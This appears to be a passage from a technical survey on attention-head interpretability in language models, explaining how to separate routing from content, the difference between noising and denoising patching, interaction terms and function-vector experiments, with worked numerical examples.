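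A feature can act as a marker for later heads, as in this multiple-choice example. Kamath and colleagues asked the model when World War II ended and offered 1776 as answer A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. The model answered "B", and the frozen graph again showed only that the model had copied the letter from the option.

The heads that carried the letter attended to positions with a "correct answer" feature. Part of this attention came from the query bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Another part came from a query feature that Luger and colleagues describe as being about to answer a multiple-choice question. To test this account, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature in the keys at option B and added it to the keys at A or C. They couldn't fully work out how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the inputs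 from other tokens.

Luger and colleagues later found that multiple-choice questions were a small part of what one of these heads does. None of the texts that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. More generally, the head matched content the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to produce such content, as in sentiment classification or a dialogue between two speakers. It copied in the same way each time, but the query and key features differed.

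Kamath and colleagues' most instructive case for separating routing from content is a yes-or-no question. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". The researchers expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. The graphs for both answers traced back to the token "banana", and the features there did not clearly explain why one prompt led to "Yes" and the other to "No".

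Different heads attended to "banana" in each case. What Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads attended from "yellow" to "banana", and their output activated a feature for plausible properties. Discordance heads attended from "red" to "banana" and activated a feature for statements that don't fit. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" did the opposite.

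In the two-by-two decomposition, the content at "banana" can't have changed, because the colour comes later in the sentence and a token can't affect earlier positions. Suppose one concordance head has a value of +1 at "banana", towards "Yes", and one discordance head has a value of −1. If the heads attend to "banana" with weights of 0.8 and 0.1 when the colour is "yellow", and 0.1 and 0.8 when it is "red", their combined output moves from 0.7 to −0.7. The whole change of 1.4 comes from routing, so a method that freezes attention would miss it.

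Kamath and colleagues confirmed the role of the queries by adding a "red" feature and subtracting a "yellow" one from the query input of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of just one head of either kind could also change the answer. Turning a "No" into a "Yes" took larger changes than the reverse, perhaps because several concordance heads check different aspects of a statement and a "Yes" requires every check to pass. The same heads also distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones, such as 18 + 6 = 23.

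### Other ways to divide a score

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, and the features they learn may not be the ones a particular head uses. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead work directly with a head's queries and keys.

1. Choose a property that might affect attention, such as whether a word belongs to the category the prompt asks for.
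2. Collect queries together with keys that match on this property, and the same queries with keys that don't, keeping everything else as similar as possible.
3. For each set, multiply every component of the query by every component of the key and average the resulting tables.
4. Subtract one average table from the other, and use a standard matrix factorisation to find the few directions in the queries and keys that account for the difference.

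In small trained heads where the right answer was known, the method recovered the correct number of directions as long as the head had room to represent all the properties separately. In heads without enough room, the properties shared directions and the method failed to separate them.

Lee and colleagues then gave Llama 3.1-8B Instruct lists of items and a question about one category. Each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, needed only one direction. Swapping these five components between two keys moved much of the attention from an item in the right category to an item in another category, and had far more effect than swapping five random directions. Some of the attention didn't move, so the head must also use information the method hadn't found.

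The researchers also gave the model statements about which object is in which box and asked where one object was. An attention head can find the box by the object's place in the order or by its identity. The order component used two or three directions, and the identity component used nine or ten. Swapping either component moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. Each attention score then splits into a part from order, a part from identity and a measured remainder. The main drawback is that researchers have to choose the properties in advance. If the directions for two properties overlap, the split also depends on which one they subtract first.

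Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weights rather than the activations. They write the query and key matrices as sums of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction from the residual stream. Training favours pieces that are needed on few inputs and can be removed on the others without changing the output. A head's attention score is then a sum over pairs of query and key pieces, including the effect of the distance between the tokens.

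They applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. One of its attention layers used 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, giving 720 pairs. The pieces usually spanned several heads. One pair produced strong attention to recent tokens across most of the layer, and removing its query piece sharply reduced that attention in every head that showed it. Studying only the best-known "previous-token head" would therefore have missed part of the mechanism.

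Another query piece was active on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it usually affected attention only after words like "it" or "there", because its partner key pieces are active on those words. A query piece can therefore be highly active and still have almost no effect on attention, since its activation is multiplied by the key piece's, which may be close to zero.

A different approach is to simplify the model before explaining it. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to every connection between two positions in a head. They then continue training with a penalty on the number of open gates, while keeping the model's prediction loss close to its original level. GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44 percent, and its loss rose from 2.25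 to about 2.29.

The sparse GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90 percent of an average edge in its attribution graphs. The query–key pairs are pairs of positions within a head, not pairs of features, so the first figure measures how many scores a researcher has to explain rather than how complicated each score is. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80 percent of the influence of "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Draye and colleagues could then trace the keys of those five heads to features for "opposite" and "large". This is a large practical gain, but it explains the retrained model, and the original may reach the same answer in a different way.

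Some of these tools are now public. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, has a page called *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* with graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs show which pairs of features contribute most to an attention score.

### From a score to an attention pattern

A complete list of the terms in one score doesn't explain the attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. In the two-city example, the largest term for "Rome" is the 4 from being a city, but "Paris" gets the same 4. Sorting the terms by size would rank first the term that doesn't distinguish the two cities.

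Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that, although their method gives the positive and negative terms for every position, they have no automatic way to pick out the important competitors. Luger and colleagues add that a head could follow a rule like "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by giving A a higher score, and that they would miss such a rule by studying one pair of positions at a time.

Competition of this kind seems to be common. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for it in the weights of GPT-2 small. For each feature in a head's output, they found the key feature that promotes it most and the query feature that attends most strongly to that key. For most output features, the same query would attend even more strongly to a distractor, another key feature that suppresses the output. Texts that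 contained the distractor also tended to activate the output feature less, as expected if it drew attention away from the promoting key.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, account directly for the competition between tokens in the softmax. They split the residual stream by the earlier component that wrote each part and by the direction in which the head reads it. They estimate how much each part affects the attention weight after the softmax, then remove the most important parts one at a time, recalculating the weight after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. An earlier version of the method used a linear approximation to attention. Compared with that version, the new one reduced the average number of connections in a circuit on the IOI task from 639 to 154 for GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 for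 Gemma-2 2B. The new version also defines the parts more precisely, so the softmax correction may not account for the whole reduction.

Even a correct explanation of the pattern on one prompt may not generalise. The model splits a year such as "1776" into "1" and "776", and Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends from the second part to the first. The feature pairs suggested that it does this for all years from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

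### From a pattern to an effect

Explaining why a head attended to a position also doesn't measure how much the output changed as a result, because that change depends on the values, which don't appear in the attention score. Friedman and colleagues point out that the features that matter for routing and for content need not be the same. For instance, a head might attend to the previous token because of its position and copy the information that the token is an adjective.

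Suppose that in the example with the two cities, the output is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", with a value of +1 at "Rome", −1 at "Paris" and 0 elsewhere. The effect of one pair of features on this output takes three steps to calculate:

1. Find what the pair contributes to the score of every position, not just the one the head attended to.
2. Subtract those contributions and recompute the softmax over all positions.
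3. Multiply each position's change in attention by its value, and add up the results.

| Feature pair removed | Largest contribution to a score | Attention on "Rome" | Attention on "Paris" | Output | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.78 | – |
| City comes next, city | 4 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| About Boris, Boris's city | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.78 |

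The pair about Boris contributes less to the score but has about twice the effect on the output. Although the pairs' contributions to the score are additive, the two falls in the table add up to more than the whole output because the pairs interact through the softmax.

A faster version replaces the second and third steps with the slope Aₚ(cₚ − Y), which Jantsch and colleagues use to send credit through queries and keys. Multiplying each position's contribution by its slope predicts falls of 0.06 and 0.42 for the two pairs, instead of 0.40 and 0.78. The estimates rank the pairs correctly here, but both are too small, as is usual when attention is saturated.

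If later layers respond to the head, the last step is to put the new attention pattern into the model, keep the head's value vectors unchanged and run the remaining layers. A researcher who wants the routing effect of a change between two prompts should replace the pair's contributions with those from the other prompt instead of removing them. Inserting clean contributions into the baseline run gives the pair's part of the pure routing effect, and inserting baseline contributions into the clean run gives its part of the total routing effect.

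## Which effect each kind of activation patching measures

In activation patching, researchers can take a head's attention pattern, queries, keys, values or whole output from a run on one prompt and insert it into a run on another. Which effect they measure depends on what they patch and which prompt they patch it into, even for the same head and the same two prompts.

### What to patch, and in which direction

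TransformerLens includes a function that patches each head's output, queries, keys, values and attention pattern, one at a time. For GPT-2 small, that takes 720 runs. Other functions restrict the patch to one position or to one entry of the attention pattern. All of them work by denoising, which copies clean activations into a run on the baseline prompt. Noising copies baseline activations into a clean run.

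With denoising, everything outside the patch starts from its baseline value, so the change in the output is a pure effect. With noising, everything else starts out clean, so the loss is a total effect, which includes the interaction. In the notation of the two-by-two decomposition, the four main cases are:

- Denoising the pattern: Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0), the pure routing effect
- Noising the pattern: Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1), the total routing effect
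- Denoising the values: Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0), the pure content effect
- Noising the values: Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), the total content effect

The table applies this to the four-position head, whose attention on the source rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while the source's value rises from 1 to 3. In the first two columns of results, the head alone determines the output. In the last two, a later head reads this head's output with a weight of 0.25 in the baseline prompt and 0.75 in the clean one, as in the eight-run example.

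| Patched | Alone, denoising | Alone, noising | With later head, denoising | With later head, noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| Values | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| Whole output | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 1.65 |

When the head acts alone, the gap between the two pattern patches is 1.2, all of it due to the interaction between routing and content. With the later head, the gap is also 1.2, but only 0.30 of it is due to that interaction. The rest involves the bypass, because noising changes the state of the rest of the network as well as the head's own content. Comparing a noising result with a denoising result therefore doesn't isolate the interaction inside a head.

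Patching the whole output, the pattern and the values separately, all in the same direction, isolates the interaction between the pattern and the values. With denoising, the effects are 0.55 for the whole output, 0.15 for the pattern and 0.10 for the values, so the interaction is 0.30 when the bypass is at baseline. With noising, the pattern and value effects add up to 2.55, compared with 1.65 for the whole output. The sum counts the interaction twice because both effects include it, so the difference of 0.90 is the interaction when the bypass is clean.

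Patching the queries or the keys alone measures only part of the routing effect, because the two interact.

Some experiments patch a product of attention and values. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) sums the attention-weighted values that the final position receives from negation words, and replaces this sum with the one from a paired prompt. The paper acknowledges that the result can reflect a change in attention, in the values, or in both. For the source in the four-position head, such a patch replaces 0.2 × 1 with 0.8 × 3, so it measures the whole change of 2.2.

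Calling noising and denoising symmetric can also mislead, because they measure different quantities. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues reject the view for this reason. It appears in *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, which describes denoising as "the symmetric choice" to its default of noising. The experiments are symmetric in the sense that exchanging the labels "clean" and "baseline" turns one into the other, apart from the sign. But with the labels fixed, their results can be as different as 0.6 and 1.8.

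### Replacement values that no prompt produces

Many experiments replace an activation with a fixed value instead of one taken from a second prompt. Zero ablation uses zeros, and mean ablation uses the activation's average over a set of prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses a constant chosen to minimize the model's loss. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) relies mainly on zero ablation but points out that zero is arbitrary and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model.

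| Replacement | Does a prompt produce it? | Kind of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the paired prompt | yes | natural: pure or total |
| Activation from a randomly drawn prompt | yes | average of natural effects, one for each prompt drawn |
| Mean over many prompts | usually not | controlled |
| Zero or an optimised constant | usually not | controlled |
| Attention pattern with blocked connections | usually not | controlled |

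Mean ablation deletes only the information that varies across the reference prompts and preserves what they have in common (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, 2024). If every reference prompt ends where a name should follow, the average activation can still encode that a name comes next, but not which name.

Resample ablation, which draws replacements at random from the same prompts, can give a different result from mean ablation. McGrath and colleagues explain that mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resample ablation averages the effects of inserting many real ones. Suppose a head's output favours Anna by 0.8 on half of the reference prompts and Boris by 0.8 on the other half. Mean ablation inserts 0, which the head never produces. Resample ablation inserts 0.8 in half of the runs and −0.8 in the rest. If a later component responds to the square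 of the head's output, it receives 0 under mean ablation and an average of 0.64 under resample ablation.

Attention knockout imposes a pattern by stopping one position from reading another. *WISH* (2026), a method for explaining models that process images and text, derives what happens to the other weights. If R is the set of blocked positions, the softmax gives each remaining position k the weight

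Aₖ / (1 − Σⱼ∈R Aⱼ).

All the remaining weights grow by the same factor. Blocking some parts of an image therefore also increases the attention on the text.

The head that attends to Anna and Boris with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 copies values of +1 and −1, so its output is 0.8. Blocking attention to Anna before the softmax moves all the attention to Boris, and the output falls by 1.8, to −1. Half of that fall comes from losing Anna's content, and the other half comes from reading more of Boris's. Setting Anna's weight to zero after the softmax leaves Boris's at 0.1, so the output falls by only 0.9, half as much, even though both experiments remove attention to Anna.

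A knockout on the clean prompt alone compares an imposed pattern with the natural one. To get a controlled direct effect, the researcher must apply the same knockout to both prompts and compare the outputs. In this example, changing "they" to "she" has no effect once Anna is blocked, because the head can read only Boris in either prompt. With more positions, the remaining attention weights could still differ between the prompts, because the knockout fixes only the blocked connection.

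Information can also bypass a knockout through another layer. To limit this, *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) blocks the final position from reading a set of intermediate positions in the last two layers rather than in a single layer.

### The first pattern patches

In their attention experiments, such as the one with the nurse and the farmer, Vig and colleagues patched attention patterns in the denoising direction, so the indirect effect they measured is purely a routing effect. To measure the direct effect, they changed the pronoun but kept the original attention weights. The two effects added up to roughly the total effect, which they found surprising in such a nonlinear model.

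*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a longer version of the study by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), states that this sum holds if changing the attention weights has the same effect whichever pronoun the prompt contains. The pure and total routing effects are then equal.

They tested the condition by comparing these two effects for every attention head and every example in one dataset. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, so the effects agreed well on average. But the line explained only 78 percent of the variation, so there may still be interactions in individual heads and prompts. The no-interaction assumption therefore describes this experiment well, but it doesn't hold for attention in general.

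### The interaction between a component and its bypass

Later researchers mostly patched whole outputs and switched to noising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a two-by-two decomposition whose factors are an attention head and its bypass, meaning the other heads in its layer and the residual stream that passes around the head. They prove that denoising measures the head's pure indirect effect, while noising also includes the interaction between the head and its bypass.

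They also derive an exact formula for the interaction, which holds because the head and the bypass add their outputs to the same residual stream.

1. Write everything after that point as a function Ψ(z), where z is the residual stream.
2. Start from the baseline value of z. Changing the head's output from baseline to clean moves z by a vector δ_M, and changing the bypass moves it by δ_B. The four possible runs are the corners of a parallelogram.
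3. The interaction is the effect of moving along δ_M when the bypass is clean, minus the effect of the same move when the bypass is at baseline.
4. That difference depends on how much the slope of Ψ along δ_M changes as z moves along δ_B. Adding up this change over the parallelogram gives

Interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram.

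As a one-dimensional example, let Ψ(z) = z², start at 0, and let the two moves be 1 and 2. The interaction is 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4, which equals the product of the moves and the second derivative, 1 × 2 × 2. If Ψ were a straight line, the second derivative and the interaction would both be zero. The bound derived from this formula replaces the average curvature with its greatest value in the parallelogram.

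Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually changed the patched activation in six IOI heads from its clean value to its baseline value. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance from the clean value, as expected from the formula when the curvature doesn't vary much.

They then ranked every head twice, by mean denoising effect and by mean noising effect. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings are identical.

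| Task and baseline | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, name tokens swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than, a year ending replaced by 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
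| Greater-than, a year ending replaced by 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI results for GPT-2 small come from the same model and task, so the choice of baseline alone can determine whether the direction of patching matters. In GPT-2 medium, the list of important heads found by patching in one direction is a very poor predictor of the list found by patching in the other.

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers that the tool Tracr compiles from short programs, because the right circuit is then known. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction above 0.00001 for any component or pair of inputs. Tracr stores each program variable in its own directions of the residual stream, so most effects add up. A method can therefore do well on these models without being tested on the interactions that are common in trained ones.

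### Why the bound does not cover a pattern and its values

The bound concerns a component and its bypass, whose outputs the model adds. A head multiplies its attention weights and values, so the interaction between them can be nonzero even when all later layers are linear. For example, when the four-position head acts alone, its interaction with the bypass is zero, but the interaction between its attention weights and values is still 1.2.

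If the later layers are nonlinear, the interaction between the attention pattern and the values has two parts. The first is the change in the attention pattern times the change in the values times the average slope of the later layers. The second comes from the curvature of those layers, much like the interaction with the bypass. Only the second part disappears when the curvature is zero.

Small edits help in both cases. If the attention on the source rises by 0.06 and the source's value rises by 0.2, the pure routing effect is 0.06, the pure content effect is 0.04 and the interaction is 0.012. The interaction is then 11 percent of the total effect, compared with 55 percent for the original changes.

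Vaidyanathan and colleagues use their bound to argue that Vig and colleagues found so little interaction because replacing "she" with "he" is a small edit. This is plausible, but the bound doesn't apply directly because Vig and colleagues patched attention weights rather than whole outputs. The position of the pronoun gives a more specific reason. The pronoun is the last word of the prompt, and each position in GPT-2 attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the swap can't change the values at any earlier position. Inside each head, attention and value can therefore change together only at the pronoun. An equally small edit in the middle of a prompt could change both at later positions too.

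### Heads that each direction misses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with unrelated names as the baseline. The table gives some of their results in units of logit difference. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and rank 1 is the largest positive effect.

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by noising effect |
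|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L4H11 | Previous Token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| L6H9 | Induction | 0.001 | 0.442 | 0.443 | 52 | 8 |

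L9H9 has the largest pure effect of any head, but the interaction cancels almost 90 percent of it. Putting its clean output into the baseline run strongly favours the right name, but removing that output from the clean run makes little difference. The four backup heads that behave like Name Movers also fall in rank, from between 4th and 12th by pure effect to between 15th and 128th by noising, so a researcher who used only noising could easily overlook them.

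The effects of the last five heads in the table are almost entirely interaction, so denoising would miss them. Noising ranks all nine of the circuit's Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads in the top 26, while denoising ranks only L5H5 that high.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that these heads matter only when other parts of the circuit are active. The heads influence routing by helping to steer the Name Movers towards "Mary" and away from "John". The baseline prompt contains neither name, so steering the Name Movers can't make them copy "Mary". Similarly, in the earlier example, a clean attention pattern made a head read "Oslo" because "Rome" was missing from the baseline text. Restoring a Name Mover's output, by contrast, inserts the content "Mary" directly.

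A baseline that reuses the same two names should make steering visible, and the two rankings agree much better with that baseline. This agreement doesn't prove the explanation, because the prompts are also closer together, which shrinks every interaction. With the closer baseline, however, even noising would leave all four Induction Heads out of the top 26.

### Patching several heads at once

Researchers usually use scores for single heads to choose a group, then patch the whole group. The scores need not add up to the effect of the group. For two components A and B, let F be the fall in the output when noising one or both. Then

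F(A and B) = F(A) + F(B) + cross-interaction.

In the greater-than task, for example, removing one early feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and removing only the next layer lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the two separate drops combined. This excess is the cross-interaction, and it arises because each layer can partly make up for the loss of the other.

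The multi-component theorem of Vaidyanathan and colleagues extends this to any group. The effect of noising a group is the sum of three parts:

- the pure indirect effect of each component
- the interaction of each component with its own bypass
- a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components.

Ten heads form 1,013 subsets of two or more heads, so knowing each head's pure effect and interaction isn't enough to predict the group's combined effect.

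Replacing the outputs of the IOI circuit's 26 heads with baseline ones lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. This is because patching the 118 heads outside the circuit raised the logit difference by 1.08 when the circuit was already patched, although it lowered it by 1.44 when the circuit was intact. Whether these heads help or hurt the model therefore depends on the state of the circuit.

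Vig and colleagues had found the same problem in the denoising direction. For attention patterns, the sum of the separate effects of all heads differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3 percent. For individual neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects added up to only 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. They concluded that neurons reinforce one another.

Much of that gap could come from the scale. Vig and colleagues measured the relative change in a ratio of two probabilities, and each addition to the logit difference multiplies that ratio. Ten neurons that each add 0.47 to the logit difference would each produce a relative change of 0.6, for a sum of 6.0. Together they would produce a relative change of about 109, even though they don't interact on the logit scale.

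### AND gates and OR gates

In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda used logic gates to explain more simply why noising and denoising disagree. Suppose components A and B both feed into C, and each is 1 when clean and 0 at baseline.

| How C combines A and B | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: needs both | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR: needs either | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum: adds them | 1 | 1 | 0 |

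In the AND case, restoring A (denoising) does nothing while B is still at baseline, but damaging A (noising) breaks a working circuit. In the OR case, restoring A is enough, and damaging it does nothing because B is also enough on its own. Noising therefore finds the parts of AND gates, and denoising finds the parts of OR gates. A head that copies "Rome" only when its pattern and values are both clean is an AND gate.

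Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) turn this account into a method in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They search for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising, then compare the connections found. They classify connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as sums, which they call ADDER gates.

A test of the labels on GPT-2 small removed one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. In the IOI circuit, AND gates typically joined heads with different functions, while OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function. These results support using the labels as a rough guide to dependence and redundancy.

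Searching in both directions also found more of the components that matter. Removing the combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone. But the two circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well when run on their own, so searching in both directions improved completeness but not accuracy.

The labels depend on a cut-off, because real effects vary in size. The pattern of the four-position head has an effect of 0.6 by denoising and 1.8 by noising. With a cut-off of 1, only the noising effect counts, so the label is AND. With a cut-off of 0.5, both effects count, so the label is ADDER. Chen, Yang and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping about the same number of connections in each direction, but they can't remove it.

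Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that AND and OR gates describe some interactions, but argue that the sign of an interaction can have more than one meaning. S-Inhibition Heads depend on the Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads, as in an AND gate. In all 36 pairs, each head mattered less after the other was removed. The Negative Name Movers also have a positive interaction with their bypass, but removing the S-Inhibition Head L8H6 halved the harm that both Negative Name Movers did to the right answer. Here a harmful head depends on a helpful one, which neither an AND gate nor an OR gate describes.

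Redundancy is just as hard to infer from the sign of the interaction. Three of the four backup heads that behave like Name Movers have negative interactions, which suggests an OR gate, but their effects barely changed when the researchers removed all the Name Movers. Another backup head, L10H2, had an interaction of only −0.07, yet its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The Name Mover L9H6 helps in the baseline run but hurts in the clean one, which no gate in the table can produce. The gate account is useful for predicting what one direction of patching might miss. The size of the interaction and further tests on pairs are better evidence of what the heads do.

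### Remove the interaction or report it?

The case for removing the interaction is that a component's score should describe only that component. If researchers want to say that a head copies names, its score shouldn't change when another head compensates. Vaidyanathan and colleagues agree that a truly modular description would have to explain and control for interactions.

The available remedies all have drawbacks. Denoising removes the interaction from the score of a single head, but it makes most of the early IOI heads look irrelevant. Choosing closer prompts shrinks the interaction, but it can leave the mechanism under study unchanged. Testing every combination of components would control for the interaction fully, but current models have far too many combinations to test.

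Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore prefer to report the interaction as a diagnostic, which also shows where a ranking from one direction is likely to fail. They acknowledge as a limitation that they could interpret the interactions in the IOI circuit because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what its heads do. If several heads share several functions, their interactions will be harder to interpret.

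The case for reporting the interaction is stronger when separating routing from content. A head that acts by steering other heads can have a pure effect near zero because the baseline prompt lacks the content to steer them towards. Removing the interaction would then remove the evidence that the head matters. Within a single head, measuring the interaction takes only one more patch than measuring the pure routing and content effects.

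## Experiments that change routing and content separately

Patching a head's whole output can show that the head matters, but not whether it matters through routing or content. Three studies from 2026 changed routing and content separately in trained models. Routing mattered more in one study, content usually mattered more in another, and the result in the third depended on which heads the researchers patched.

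### Function vectors

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. After "swim: swam" and "make: made", for instance, it may complete "run:" with "ran". Researchers had already found that a small set of attention heads gathers information about the task at the last token. They call the sum of those heads' outputs a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream of a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

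*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* studies how the examples in a prompt combine into a function vector. To find the relevant heads, it shuffles the answers among the examples so that the prompt no longer shows the task. It then replaces one head's output at a time with that head's average over intact prompts and measures how much the probability of the right answer rises. It keeps 20 to 70 heads per model.

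In Gemma-2-2B, the function vector was close to a weighted sum of the vectors that the examples produce one at a time, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. An example can therefore affect the function vector through its own vector or through the weight that vector gets.

The weights shifted when the examples could attend to one another. To find out what the model gains from this, Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary "connected" run with an "isolated" run on the same text. In the isolated run, they set all attention between different examples, and between the examples and the new question, to zero. Tokens could still attend within their own example, and the last token could still attend to everything.

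The difference was clearest for ambiguous prompts. The example "let: let" is consistent with both forming the past tense and copying the word, while "make: made" is consistent only with forming the past tense. In one test, Gemma-2-2B was given ten past-tense examples, three of them unambiguous. In the isolated run, 32 percent of the function-vector heads' attention to the examples went to those three, close to the 30 percent expected from an even split. In the connected run, the share was 61 percent. On tasks without ambiguity, connecting the examples mostly weakened the heads' bias toward recent examples.

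### Four combinations of routing and content

A shift in attention doesn't show that the function vector improved because of it. Wang and colleagues therefore took the queries and keys from one run and the values from either that run or the other. They patched every head in the model, but only for attention from the last token.

Let F(i, j) be the accuracy with routing from run i and content from run j, where run 0 is the isolated run and run 1 is the connected one. To measure F(i, j), they extracted the function vector from the patched run, added it to prompts without examples, and recorded the best accuracy over a range of layers and strengths. They then used the Shapley split to divide the gain from connecting the examples, F(1, 1) − F(0, 0), between routing and content. This split averages each factor's effect over the two states of the other factor.

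Wang and colleagues ran this experiment on six models and ten tasks, using prompts with three, five or ten examples. For ambiguous prompts, they also tested two placements of the unambiguous examples. They counted a share as active if it was at least 0.05 (five percentage points of accuracy).

| Prompts | Routing only | Content only | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 93 | 3 | 53 | 31 | 180 |
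| Unambiguous | 25 | 5 | 12 | 48 | 90 |

On ambiguous prompts, routing was active in 146 of 180 configurations and content in 56. The average routing share was also usually larger and more consistently positive than the content share. These results are good evidence that connecting the examples helps mainly by changing where the last token attends.

The contribution of content varied much more between models. On ambiguous prompts, content was active in 22 of 30 configurations for Gemma-2-9B but in only 1 of 30 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For Gemma-2-2B on unambiguous prompts, content was active in 6 of 15 configurations and routing in 4. The cut-off counts only gains, so a content share of −0.20 falls in the same class as a share of zero. Wang and colleagues found that connected values sometimes made the function vector worse, so content may have done harm in some of the "routing only" cases.

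### What the Shapley shares hide

The counts don't reveal the interaction either. Here are two hypothetical configurations with the same shares.

| F(0, 0) | F(1, 0) | F(0, 1) | F(1, 1) | Routing share | Content share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Both rows would be classified as "both", although changing only the content has no effect in the lower row. Wang and colleagues plot the four accuracies for each configuration, so readers can work out the interaction from the charts.

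The shift from 32 to 61 percent of attention on the unambiguous examples suggests the interaction could have either sign. Suppose the readout is linear and connecting the examples raises the value of every ambiguous example by 0.1. This adds 0.068 to the output when the ambiguous examples get 68 percent of the attention, but 0.039 when they get 39 percent, so the interaction is −0.029. If the values of the unambiguous examples rise by 0.1 instead, the gain grows from 0.032 to 0.061 and the interaction is +0.029.

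Wang and colleagues also held the routing at its connected state and compared the function vectors built from isolated and connected values. The cosine similarity between the two versions ranged from about 0.75 to 0.98, so the values changed the vector's direction noticeably but not drastically. Lengthening the vector alone would hardly affect the accuracy, because the accuracy is the best over many strengths.

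To find the source of the routing, Wang and colleagues replaced the last token's query with one from a prompt in which they had changed either the examples or the new question. On most ambiguous tasks, changing the question mainly reduced the total attention on the examples. Changing the examples moved attention from unambiguous examples to ambiguous ones, and usually lowered accuracy more. Examples can therefore help determine how much other examples count, as "she" did for the two names. The exception was a task about capital letters, where the question had more influence on which examples the heads attended to most.

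Routing and content are separated only in the last token's attention. A gain from changing content there can still depend on routing in earlier layers, and a gain from changing routing can still depend on content that earlier heads copied.

### Heads that count evidence

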